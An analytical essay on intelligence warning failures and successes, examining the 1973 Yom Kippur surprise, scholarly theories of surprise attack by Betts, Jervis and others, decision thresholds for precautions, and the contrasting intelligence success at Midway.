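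The critics had a point about Dayan. Elazar lost his post for trusting an assessment that Dayan had also trusted. On the morning of 6 October, after both had seen Marwan's warning, Dayan still wanted to call up fewer men than Elazar did. Dayan, Israel's most famous soldier, also had opinions of his own that did not come from Aman. He later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies". Officers who assessed the Arabs as too weak to attack knew that Dayan already thought so. Ephraim Kam, a later head of research at Aman, described this as feedback, in which leaders create a climate of opinion that affects the analysts, who then give the leaders information that supports it.

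Israel's leaders responded to the warnings in different ways, and people who say simply that they ignored them usually get the roles wrong. Zeira and Shalev saw nearly all the evidence and rejected what it implied. Dayan and Elazar knew much of it and accepted Aman's interpretation, though they had not done so in the spring. Meir was uneasy and asked for reassurance, which Aman gave her. When she received a warning that Aman no longer contradicted, she acted on it within hours.

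### Why Aman did not change its mind

Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski looked for an explanation in the character of Aman's chiefs. They drew on the idea of "need for cognitive closure", a trait that Bar-Joseph and McDermott later attributed to Stalin. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early answer and stick to it, stop looking for evidence against it, and become impatient with anyone who brings them some.

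Much of Zeira's behaviour fits the theory. On 1 October he refused to call up more analysts, and he kept the special means off. Before the war, Colonel Danny Matt remarked after one of Zeira's lectures that he would have preferred an intelligence chief "less certain about things". A comparison with Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, also supports the theory. In 1967 Yariv assumed that Egypt would not fight Israel while its army was tied down in Yemen, but he abandoned that assumption within days when he saw how the Egyptian air force was deploying.

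The theory's weakness is that most of the evidence for Zeira's need for closure is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Anyone who sticks to a mistaken belief will afterwards seem unable to bear doubt. Moreover, Aman adopted the Concept under Yariv, the more open-minded chief, and American intelligence agreed with it. Zeira's personality probably explains why Aman held on to the Concept through 4 and 5 October better than it explains why Aman believed it in September. According to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, Bar-Joseph argues in a later book that warnings often fail because of conscious acts by the heads of intelligence. That argument fits the special means affair more directly than a theory about how people process information.

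Other writers put more weight on political choices. JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* describes Israelis asking whether Meir and Dayan had a mistaken conception of their own, separate from Aman's. Hussein had come partly to persuade Meir that the situation could not last and that Israel should open peace talks, but she treated what he said as a question about Syrian tanks. Mobilising also carried political risks, with an election due within weeks. Dayan said on television on the evening of 6 October that Israel had deliberately not called up its reserves until it was certain of war. He was partly making excuses, but he and Meir could have mobilised on a 20 per cent chance of war, and nobody at Aman could have stopped them.

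The more extreme claim, that the leaders expected the attack and let it happen, does not fit the records. Meir repeatedly told her ministers that she was angry at being surprised, and Dayan was close to a breakdown by the second day.

Deception helped Egypt surprise Israel. The exercise gave Aman a good alternative explanation for the Egyptian buildup, and secrecy kept nearly everyone who might have contradicted it from knowing about the planned attack. But the deception did not fool Siman-Tov or the naval intelligence officers, and an exercise on the canal could not explain the Syrian deployment or the Soviet evacuation.

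Zeira blamed the Mossad. In a 1993 book he claimed that Marwan had been a double agent who fed Israel the Concept on Egypt's behalf and then warned of war too late to matter. Journalists and historians worked out who Marwan was, and in 2007 an Israeli arbitrator ruled that Zeira had leaked his identity. Within weeks Marwan fell to his death from his London flat, and Egypt gave him a hero's funeral.

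The claim resurfaced in September 2025, when the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation by Ronen Bergman based on unpublished intelligence files. According to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy*, the investigation reported that from late August Marwan took part in meetings at which Sadat and Assad settled how to fight and chose 6 October. It said he did not report this to the Mossad, and instead gave it other dates and assessments that there would be no war. The newspaper also quoted Shlomo Gazit, who succeeded Zeira at Aman, calling Marwan the central cog in Egypt's deception plan. Okaz adds that Marwan's reassurances led Israel to end its alert in August.

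The Mossad called the findings baseless. Its chief, David Barnea, had already denied that Marwan was a double agent when the agency published some of Marwan's reports in 2023, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel*. In *A Question of Loyalty*, Bar-Joseph reviews the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and finds them groundless. Brookings reports that most experts who have examined the evidence agree with him.

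Zeira's theory has trouble explaining why Egypt would let its agent warn of war. Marwan raised the alarm in April, when Sadat did intend to attack. He then reported that Sadat no longer thought he needed the missing weapons, which was the fact most likely to overturn the Concept. His last warning set off the mobilisation several hours before the attack, on a day when Egypt needed every hour. The late change of plan is an ordinary explanation for his error about the time, which looks suspicious. The new claim about the August meetings is more serious, but it conflicts with the Brookings account, in which only about a dozen officers attended that month's planning talks and Egypt and Syria did not fix the date until 3 October.

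Even if Marwan had worked for Egypt, this would be only a partial defence of Zeira. Hussein's warning, the photographs of the Golan and the Soviet evacuation did not come from Marwan, and Zeira dismissed or failed to act on all of them.

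## Whether such surprises can be avoided: the argument after 1973

Israel had better sources in 1973 than most governments ever have, but the attack still surprised its leaders. The Agranat Commission blamed particular officers and Aman's monopoly on assessment, which implied that other officers and more agencies would have done better. Over the next few years, several political scientists argued that no reorganisation could rule out such surprises. Some added that people who dismissed accurate warnings had often reasoned no worse than those who believed them.

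### Why each remedy creates a new fault

Betts made the best-known case against organisational cures in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He argued that analysts cannot reach certainty because the evidence is ambiguous, their own judgment is ambivalent, and reforms weaken over time. He judged the usual remedies either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create a new problem while solving the old one. Even as a junior staff member of the US National Security Council, a post he held briefly, he never had time to read every analysis relevant to his work.

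A rule telling officials to trust finished analysis over raw reports would have done harm in October 1973 but helped in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In 1973, officials disregarded signs of war because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished assessments. In 1974, according to a Senate committee that Betts cites, American officials made the opposite mistake, concentrating on the latest raw reports and giving too little weight to refined analysis.

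Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Analysts will report every exercise as an attack if they always assume the worst, or if they expect punishment for missing a war but not for a false alarm. The political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which a leader hears competing views from advocates of roughly equal influence, skill and information. Betts replied that this would strengthen mistaken arguments along with correct ones, and that leaders who are not experts have trouble judging between experts who disagree. Governments have also set up centres to combine information from several agencies. According to a CIA review of his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts objected that such centres reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to sharing information and become large, entrenched bureaucracies.

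Israelis proposed six reforms after the war, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts pointed out that the United States already had a counterpart to each, and American intelligence had missed the attack too. But the Americans had largely deferred to Aman, so their failure was not a fair test of whether such institutions help.

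Betts blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders. The 1973 war fits this explanation poorly, because Zeira and Shalev, who made the central mistake, were in charge of the analysis.

The claim that surprise is inevitable doesn't imply that any particular attack was bound to succeed. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) makes this distinction in *Why Intelligence Fails*, after studying two American failures, over the Iranian revolution and over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. For example, if an intelligence service has a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attack, and ten enemies independently try to surprise it, the chance that it will detect all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. Raising the detection rate above 90 per cent is still worthwhile. Betts advised making incremental changes and avoiding radical ones, according to a summary by the Federation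 of American Scientists (2007).

### How beliefs absorb contrary evidence

Five years before the war, Jervis (1968) had proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and do so more when the information is ambiguous or when they are more confident in the theory. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, including some cards with suits in the wrong colour. People took longer to recognise these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

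Expectations can have the same effect on trained observers. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a radar operator misread his screen and reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The captain had drilled his crew aggressively to expect an attack. The crew of a nearby destroyer had not trained this way, and their operator read the same track correctly. Jervis attributes the error largely to the training, though the comparison involves only two ships.

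Jervis did not think people should simply keep an open mind. "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much," he wrote. He argued that nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and that a theory with a lot of evidence behind it should survive a few facts that do not fit. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had moved relative to its neighbours. He knew that stars do not do this, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The object was Neptune, and he missed the chance to discover it. But most observations that contradict well-established astronomy are mistakes, and an astronomer who pursued all of them would get little done.

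Jervis also pointed out that some evidence cannot settle a question, however carefully people study it. To someone looking with one eye, a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can produce the same image. In terms of Bayes' rule, that image has a likelihood ratio of 1. German divisions on the Soviet border were similar evidence for someone judging whether Germany planned an attack or an ultimatum. Jervis thought people were more often too closed to new information than too open to it, but he doubted that openness separated those who proved right from those who proved wrong. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler in the 1930s, yet he did not consider each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better.

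Beliefs also affect what an intelligence service looks for. It asks for information about the dangers it knows, receives it, and becomes more convinced that those dangers are the ones that matter. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, calls this the streetlight effect. According to Copple, Zeira watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a sweeping bombing campaign because Egyptian doctrine called for one at the start of a war, but Egypt had decided to attack without one.

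Ephraim Kam, a former senior analyst at Israel's defence ministry, was similarly pessimistic in his 1988 book *Surprise Attack*. He drew on eleven attacks, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940 to the war of October 1973. He traced surprise to individual analysts' mistakes, which their organisations and superiors then compounded, and found that safeguards usually fail. He still recommended that intelligence services encourage openness and issue warnings at a lower level of certainty.

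Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy at the US Naval War College, observed that a defender may be right at first that a plan is too risky for the enemy to try, and therefore not guard against it, which makes the plan much less risky. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, calls this Handel's risk paradox. Wirtz adds that the stronger side tends to ask how an attack would fare against an alert defence, while the weaker side plans to strike before the defence is alert. Both can therefore be right about the military balance and still disagree about whether the attack makes sense.

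The paradox fits Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian crossing of the canal well. It fits Barbarossa less well, because Handel thought surprise mainly attracts the weak, and Germany in 1941 was not weak. It also gives analysts little help in predicting attacks, because most plans that look reckless are reckless, and nobody carries them out.

*Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, by the Israeli political scientist Ben-Zvi (1995), argues that some of these writers underestimated people's ability to change their minds. His example was Dayan. On 24 September 1973 the head of Israel's Northern Command reported that Syrian tanks were massing on the border at an unprecedented rate. Dayan ordered a study of a possible limited attack on the Golan, and after visiting the front two days later he came to see that danger as immediate. He still believed that Israel controlled the skies,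 which according to the Concept should have ruled out an attack. Ben-Zvi thought Israel's worst misjudgment concerned what the Arab armies could do, since some of its leaders had revised their view of what those armies intended.

Dayan only partly changed his mind. He thought King Hussein was exaggerating, and on the last morning he still wanted the smaller call-up. But his case shows that evidence can sway someone with a strong prior belief, especially if he goes to look at the tanks himself.

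### Judging with hindsight

Barbarossa, Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war are famous because the attacks came. Historians seldom write about the months when similar warnings arrived and no attack followed. Jervis notes that anyone who looks only at failures cannot test what caused them, because the same supposed cause may have been present in successes too.

Suppose troops mass on a border in 100 crises and ten of these end in an attack. In nine of the ten, an agent had reported the attack beforehand. A historian who studies only those ten will conclude that governments should believe such reports. But if agents had also reported a coming attack in 27 of the 90 crises that ended peacefully, then only nine of the 36 reports, or 25 per cent, were right. These numbers are invented. Nobody has assembled the real ones, because few people record crises that ended peacefully.

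The same difficulty applies to dissenters. Lieutenant Siman-Tov was right in October 1973, and his arguments were good. But in a large army, some officer is probably predicting war in almost any tense month, and people remember him only if war follows.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the results they believed had occurred. A commission of inquiry knows which reports turned out to be true, so it can put them in order and leave out the rest. In *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, Chan (1979) urged caution about after-the-fact explanations of warning failures.

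Jervis argues that inquiries often reason backwards, inferring from a wrong answer that the thinking must have been bad. He distinguishes two senses of failure: an estimate that events contradict, and one that falls short of what good analysts could have produced. American analysts failed in the first sense over Iraq in 2003, and they also made real errors. But Jervis thinks correcting those errors would have made them less certain without fundamentally changing their conclusion.

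Hindsight can also become an excuse for every error. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, try to avoid both mistakes by asking who was surprised, in what way and when, and by separating excusable errors from avoidable, negligent or reckless ones. By that standard, Aman's doubts in August 1973 look excusable, but Zeira's decision in October to leave the listening devices off does not, because he did not need to know the outcome to see that they could provide evidence.

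### When a doubtful leader should still act

Much of the argument about surprise concerns whether leaders should have believed the warnings. They also had to decide what to do while they were unsure. Let $p$ be the probability of attack, $C$ the cost of a precaution and $A$ the loss it would avert if the attack came. The precaution pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{A}$$

This is the comparison from Stalin's case, except that the defender now pays $C$ whether or not an attack comes. If an alert costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 2 per cent. A leader who is 95 per cent sure that no attack is coming should therefore still order the alert, even though he may be right to doubt the warning.

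The probability has to cover the same period as the alert. Suppose a leader estimates a 20 per cent chance of attack in the next year, spread evenly over the weeks, and each week on alert costs 1. The chance in any one week is about 0.4 per cent, well below the 2 per cent threshold, so strategic warning alone would not justify a year on alert. It might justify lasting improvements such as better shelters, and the leader could wait to order an alert until there was a sign that the danger had risen.

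#### Precautions that may start a war

Stalin feared that mobilising would provoke Germany. To include such a fear, let $q$ be the chance that the precaution starts a war that would not otherwise have happened, and $W$ the loss from fighting a war for which the country is prepared. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C + qW}{A + qW}$$

With $C$ at 1 and both $A$ and $W$ at 50, a 10 per cent chance of provoking war raises the threshold from 2 to about 11 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance raises it to about 18 per cent. Fear of provocation can therefore be a good reason to ignore a warning that would otherwise call for action. But $q$ differs between precautions. Calling up a million men might alarm a neighbour, while hiding aircraft under camouflage nets would not.

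An alert may also persuade the enemy to call off an attack, a benefit that leaders overlook if they think only about provocation. If alerts would stop half of all planned attacks, the threshold in the example with a 10 per cent risk of provocation falls from 11 to 7.5 per cent.

#### How false alarms wear down belief

A low threshold for going on alert will produce many false alarms. If a leader goes on alert 100 times, each with a 3 per cent chance of attack, about 97 of the alerts will look like mistakes. The 100 alerts will cost 100 in total and avert a loss of 150 on average, so the policy is sound, though the public, the army and the treasury may disagree.

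The leader may also lose faith in the source, and to some extent he should. Suppose he thinks a source is equally likely to be good, so that an attack follows 40 per cent of its warnings, or nearly worthless, so that an attack follows 1 per cent. The first warning then implies about a 20 per cent chance of attack. After five false alarms the next warning implies only about 4 per cent, and after eight it implies less than 2 per cent. With the 2 per cent threshold, he should keep going on alert until the eighth false alarm, even though he will think well before then that the source is probably nearly worthless.

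This calculation treats every quiet period as evidence against the source. But Handel and Shlaim both stressed that some periods are quiet because the alert itself deterred the attack. If the alerts in this example deter half of all planned attacks, the chance that the enemy is planning an attack is still about 11 per cent after five false alarms. The leader rarely knows how many attacks his alerts have deterred.

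When an alert ends without an attack, the person who called for precautions may lose credibility along with the source of the warning. Betts reports, in a footnote based on information from Handel, that after the spring 1973 alert ended quietly, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. Kam's advice to warn at a lower level of certainty would make such episodes more common.

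Stating a probability would help a source stay credible when no attack follows its warnings. A source that says "war is coming" fifty times and is wrong each time has discredited itself. If it had instead said "there is a 3 per cent chance" each time, the absence of an attack would not discredit it, because even if all fifty estimates were exactly right, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no attack.

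### Devil's advocates and competing assessments

The best-known Israeli reform is a small review unit inside Aman whose officers argue against the prevailing assessment. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". It can send its papers to the head of Aman and to political leaders without the approval of the analysts it criticises. If the unit takes up a junior officer's dissent, that dissent no longer disappears just because his superior agrees with headquarters.

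Nobody has measured how well the unit works. It did not prevent the surprise of October 2023, but one failure in fifty years is weak evidence of how many bad assessments it improved. Those improvements would be hard to see from outside, because there is no disaster to investigate when an assessment is corrected before it reaches the cabinet.

Betts counted devil's advocacy among the remedies with mixed effects. An officer whose job is to disagree will do so whether or not the assessment is wrong, so his disagreement alone is almost no evidence of an error (its likelihood ratio is near 1). A leader can learn only from his arguments, which take time to assess properly. Unassigned dissent is more informative because the dissenter risks his reputation when his job doesn't require it, as the head of Aman's Jordan desk did when he told Shalev that war was coming.

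Leaders can also treat a real dissenter as a devil's advocate. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum in October 1964 questioning the assumptions behind American policy in Vietnam. His colleagues came to treat him as the official doubter, which let them feel they had heard the other side without having to change the policy.

Competing assessments avoid part of this problem, because each agency believes what it writes. But Chan argued that a pluralistic intelligence community was unlikely to cure the failures behind past surprises and might make them worse. Agencies that rely on the same sources can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then reassures a leader more than it should. If they disagree, the leader can choose the assessment he prefers. Competition also doesn't always favour the more accurate side. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts,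 known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strength and aims. Team B was more alarmed than the CIA's own analysts, and much of what it wrote about Soviet weapons proved exaggerated.

Even a correct dissent has to arrive at the right time to change a decision. According to Jervis, intelligence has most influence after leaders have started to care about a problem and before they have made up their minds, which is often a short period. In September 1944 the Allies were about to drop troops behind German lines as far as Arnhem in the Netherlands when decoded messages showed more and better German forces there than the planners had expected. Jervis thinks the commanders would never have approved the operation if they had known this earlier. By the time they learned it, reversing the decision would have been too painful, and they went ahead, with heavy losses.

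Some leaders do not want to hear doubts. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, told a scholar who thought presidents should hear conflicting views, "You're wrong. Presidents should be given confidence." He had a point, since a leader who felt every uncertainty might never decide anything. A review unit can do little to help a leader who shares Acheson's view.

### Planning without certain warning

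Copple concludes from this history that planners should assume they will have only ambiguous warning, and should base their plans on the enemy's posture and readiness for war. American planners have traditionally distinguished ambiguous warning from unambiguous warning, and associated the latter with high confidence. Copple reports a growing belief in Washington, below the most senior ranks, that unambiguous warning will always come in time for final preparations. Plans that depend on such warning will fail if it does not come.

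A competent attacker will try to keep the evidence ambiguous, so a defender who waits for the contradictions to disappear lets the attacker decide how long he waits. Copple points out that in October 1973 Egypt only had to supply enough contrary evidence to delay an Israeli call-up by two days, and did not have to hide its army. On 4 October, for example, Egypt announced that it had released 20,000 reservists, as it might at the end of an exercise.

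Copple's historical argument is weaker. Copple says there are dozens of cases like Pearl Harbor for every success like the American prediction of the war in Ukraine, but does not count the ambiguous warnings that came to nothing. The article also says little about false alarms and provocation, which would both increase if governments acted on ambiguous evidence. These omissions matter more for deciding which precautions a government should take early than for the case against waiting for certainty.

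A government can deal with much of this by setting a different threshold for each precaution. The table applies the formula above to invented costs, with $W = 50$.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted | Chance of provoking war | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse aircraft and staff the radar | 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Call up some reservists | 1 | 50 | 0% | 2% |
| Mobilise fully | 5 | 80 | 10% | 12% |

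A leader who puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent should take the first two precautions and hold off on the third.

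## When leaders believed the warning

Jervis urged other scholars to study intelligence successes as well as failures, but he admits in *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) that he did not do so himself. The roundtable reviews Bar-Joseph and McDermott's *Intelligence Success and Failure*, one of the few books to examine both. The most famous success is the Battle of Midway, which the US Navy won six months after Pearl Harbor with many of the same intelligence officers.

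### What the codebreakers knew before Midway

In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, decided to capture Midway, a small American base well over 1,000 miles northwest of Honolulu. He mainly wanted to draw out and destroy the American aircraft carriers, which had escaped damage in December. A second force would attack the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, as a diversion. According to Parker's *Priceless Advantage*, Japan had ten carriers that May and the United States had three. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, could not defend everywhere.

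Rochefort's unit in Hawaii and its sister stations in Melbourne and Washington could by now read part of the Japanese naval code JN25. Nimitz told Washington on 26 May that the Americans intercepted about 60 per cent of Japanese messages and decoded 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. They filled some of the gaps with traffic analysis, working out what ships were doing from who radioed whom.

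Many of the useful messages were routine, about escorts, charts and a conference on landing tactics. By 8 May Rochefort's unit had correctly concluded that four carriers were forming a strike force under Admiral Nagumo. On 18 May the Americans read Nagumo's request for weather reports, in which he mentioned attacking from the northwest. Other versions of the message put the launching point fifty miles northwest of a place the Japanese called AF.

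The Americans had good reason to think that AF was Midway. Japanese place codes beginning with A stood for American places, and AK was Pearl Harbor. In March a Japanese plane reporting on the weather near Midway had mentioned AF, according to Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025). But on 12 May Nimitz wrote that the target might be Oahu, and the next day the Americans read a Japanese request for charts that included one of Pearl Harbor.

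### The water shortage

By 16 May Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, agreed that the main attack would fall on Midway. Several officers in Washington disagreed. Commander John Redman's codebreaking section thought AF was a radio designation, not a place. The war planners under Admiral Richmond Turner expected an offensive in mid-June against Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji, and others suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. Around 20 May Turner quarrelled with Redman about the role of one Japanese fleet. Turner wanted the codebreaking stations to "assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct", but Redman never got the chance to pass this on.

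According to NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), an article by the US codebreaking agency, Rochefort and the analyst Jasper Holmes devised a way to check whether AF meant Midway. The Navy told the Midway garrison by undersea cable to send Hawaii an uncoded radio message complaining about its water supply. On 22 May the Melbourne station published a decoded Japanese report that AF had only enough water for two weeks. Parker cautions that there is no direct evidence that the Navy planned this as a trick, but the Japanese report survives.

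Parker's dates suggest that Nimitz was already acting on educated guesses before the water test produced a result. He ordered one carrier force back from the South Pacific on 16 May and told both of his forces to hurry on 18 May, before anyone had read the Japanese report about water. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Midway* explains the test by saying that Nimitz could not rely on such guesses, but the test seems to have mattered more in Washington, where it ended the argument about whether AF meant Midway.

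It was a very good test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doubter in Washington thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that AF is Midway. If it is, there is perhaps an even chance that the Japanese will hear the complaint and repeat it in a message that the Americans intercept and decode. If AF is somewhere else, the chance that a decoded message that week will report AF short of water is perhaps 1 in 200. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.005, or 100, so the report raises the doubter's estimate from 25 to 97 per cent. Hearing nothing would have lowered it only to about 14 per cent. The doubter could also follow the argument without knowing anything about codebreaking.

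But the test showed only what AF meant. If the Japanese had been planting false messages about an attack on Midway, they would have called the island AF in those too. General Marshall worried about deception because one Japanese unit had given Midway as its postal address, which he thought "a little bit too thick". Nimitz answered that faking the messages would have required radio deception on a grand scale.

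Marshall's worry was reasonable, because the Americans were about to fool the Japanese in the same way with only two ships. At General MacArthur's suggestion, a seaplane tender and a cruiser sailed around the Coral Sea exchanging the kind of messages that carriers send. Japanese analysts told Yamamoto that an American carrier force was still there.

### Why Nimitz trusted Layton and Rochefort

Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, and Rochefort had failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *The Battle of Midway*, Wirtz (2025) argues that Nimitz still trusted them because he and his staff made an effort to learn how the two men produced their estimates, and the intelligence officers explained it in detail. Officially, Rochefort was supposed to send raw data to Redman's section in Washington, which would combine it with other material and report to the commanders. If Nimitz had relied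 on that route alone, his intelligence would have come from people who doubted that AF was Midway.

Layton and Rochefort had also been right recently. The Cipher Brief's *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence, Decisive Action* traces Nimitz's trust to their accurate predictions before the Battle of the Coral Sea in early May. On 2 March, Layton had warned of a Japanese offensive near Hawaii in the week starting 5 March, and Japanese seaplanes bombed Oahu on the night of 4 March. Their record was still short and included mistakes. In mid-May, Layton confused preparations for a second seaplane raid with those for Midway.

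General Delos Emmons, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, thought the Japanese would attack Oahu again. He told Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do, not what they seemed to intend. Nimitz assigned Captain James Steele to re-examine all of Layton and Rochefort's evidence and argue the opposite case at every opportunity. Steele spent weeks looking for a serious flaw and found none, which was some evidence that their estimate was sound.

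The timing of the attack was also disputed. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) reproduces a 1944 account in which Washington rejected Rochefort's date of 3 June. Rochefort replied that if the fleet prepared and nothing happened, "we may look silly", but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not prepare and he was right, the result would be another Pearl Harbor. Safford disliked Redman and got part of the story second-hand, so the wording may not be exact. In Parker's version, the codebreakers solved the cipher that hid Japanese dates on 25 May, and Rochefort then predicted attacks on the Aleutians on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. Nimitz accepted these dates despite objections from his staff.

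Nimitz could act without relying entirely on the forecast. Wirtz points out that the position Nimitz chose for his carriers would also let them protect Pearl Harbor if the Japanese went there instead. But moving them left the approaches to Australia and New Zealand unguarded.

On 27 May Layton forecast that the Japanese would attack on the morning of 4 June, on a bearing of 325 degrees from Midway, and that the defenders would sight them at about seven o'clock, 175 miles out. He was very nearly right. American aircraft sank all four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost one. The intelligence still had gaps, as the Americans never detected Yamamoto's own battleship force some 700 miles west of Midway.

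Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the defence of Alaska, received intelligence from the same codebreakers but twice dismissed it as a Japanese deception. Nimitz's headquarters had warned him that the Japanese were heading for Kiska and possibly Attu, at the far end of the Aleutians. He kept his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak, and the Japanese took both islands.

### Stalin in the autumn of 1941

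Bar-Joseph and McDermott compare pairs of decisions within the same war, so that the country and the enemy stay much the same while the use of intelligence varies. They first compare Stalin's rejection of the warnings of June 1941 with his decisions before the Battle of Moscow that October. This time he accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, moved troops west to fight the Germans, and stayed in Moscow.

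They attribute the change to what they call fear of invalidity, a reluctance to decide quickly after a hasty conclusion has proved disastrous. Stalin had settled on an answer too early in June. In the autumn he was slower to reach a conclusion and more willing to listen, and his officers were less afraid to speak.

Israeli leaders also believed a warning during the Yom Kippur War. On 12 October 1973, six days into the war, the Mossad learned that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Its officials bypassed the normal channels to reach their chief, who was in a meeting with Golda Meir's inner circle. Israeli leaders dropped their plans to seek a ceasefire and prepared for the attack, which they defeated.

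General Douglas MacArthur is the contrasting case. North Korea's invasion of the South surprised the United States in June 1950, and China's intervention surprised it again that autumn. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted they were North Koreans. Once it was obvious that Chinese units had entered Korea, he said they were only volunteers.

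The reviewers mostly admired the book but doubted parts of this explanation. Dahl thought the evidence that Stalin had learned from June was mostly that he listened the second time. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, asked what could prove the theory wrong. If Stalin had erred again in October, the authors could have blamed his narcissism, and since he did not, they introduced a new factor. Jeffrey Friedman, another political scientist, noted that concluding an attack will not happen is different from concluding that one will.

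Friedman's point matters here because a leader who believes a welcome report might still reject an unwelcome one. To believe the warnings in June, Stalin would have had to accept that his whole policy had failed. The autumn intelligence was good news, because it let him move troops to where he badly needed them.

Much of the contrast also has a simpler explanation, which is that warnings are easier to believe and act on once a war has begun. Bar-Joseph observes that in the attacks he and McDermott studied, victims were never ready for the one that began the war but were often ready for later ones. By then, nobody needs convincing that the enemy is willing to attack, preparing for the next attack cannot provoke a war, and the government has already paid for much of the mobilisation. Midway, Moscow and the Israeli success of 12 October all happened in wartime, so easier conditions may explain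 part of what looks like better judgment.

Personality must still explain some of the differences in how leaders respond to warnings. Bar-Joseph points out that Stalin and Zhukov disagreed in June 1941 despite having similar evidence, as did Nimitz and Theobald a year later.

### How much did Sorge's report decide?

In the popular version of the Moscow story, which McTaggart tells in an article for Warfare History Network, Stalin moved his Siberian divisions on the word of one spy, Richard Sorge. Sorge had earlier warned of the German invasion. *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* describes how Moscow had filed those warnings among its unreliable reports, then needed to know whether Japan would join the war. Sorge's ring was well placed to find out. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, the ring sent Moscow the decisions that Japan's leaders made in the emperor's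 presence between July and September 1941.

The dates of the troop movements make Sorge's influence look smaller. *Sorge in Tokyo* (Oleson, 2024) cites a count of 28 divisions sent west from the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Far East between 23 June and the end of December, and says many historians have credited Sorge with the transfer. Operation Barbarossa's *The Siberian Divisions and the Battle for Moscow in 1941-42*, a page on a researcher's website, counts only 14 that moved from August onwards, and argues that his reports could have influenced only these transfers. If both counts are right, half the divisions had left before Sorge could have made any difference. RealClearHistory's *Myth of Stalin's 'Siberian Divisions'* (2017) goes further and treats the whole story as a myth.

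Fourteen divisions were still a large force, and Sorge's reports may have made Stalin more willing to send them. But he might well have sent them anyway, because the Germans were approaching Moscow. The division counts cannot show whether the reports influenced him, because they record only when troops moved.

### Precise warning and a receptive leader

Dahl argues that preventing an attack takes both precise tactical warning and a receptive leader. He bases this theory mainly on a comparison of Pearl Harbor with Midway, then tests it on nine more cases, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He also tests it on terrorism, including the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993.

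Dahl finds that persuading commanders was the hardest part in the military cases, according to a review of his book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in Strategic Studies Quarterly by Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel. In the terrorism cases, a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much as the difficulty of persuasion. Sculerati suggests a reason Dahl does not consider, which is that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers are trying to build a case for court and may discard a report they could not use there. A second review in the same journal criticizes Dahl for treating the nine extra cases too briefly and for examining only the Americans in the 1973 war, not the Israeli leaders who had to decide.

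The most serious objection is that historians may call leaders receptive only once they know what happened. If the only sign that Nimitz was receptive is that he acted on the warning, calling him receptive explains nothing. Dahl himself makes a similar complaint about Stalin's learning. At Midway, though, there is evidence from before the battle. Nimitz had asked how his officers reached their estimates and had appointed Steele to challenge those estimates. Theobald, in his own plans, had dismissed the same kind of intelligence as deception.

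The comparison with Pearl Harbor is weaker because both the commander and the warning differed. Nimitz was probably more receptive than Kimmel, but he also received a forecast with a date, a place and a compass bearing, while Kimmel received nothing that specific. This comparison therefore can't show how Kimmel would have responded to Layton's forecast of 27 May. Comparing Nimitz with Theobald and Emmons is fairer, since all three saw reports from the same codebreakers.

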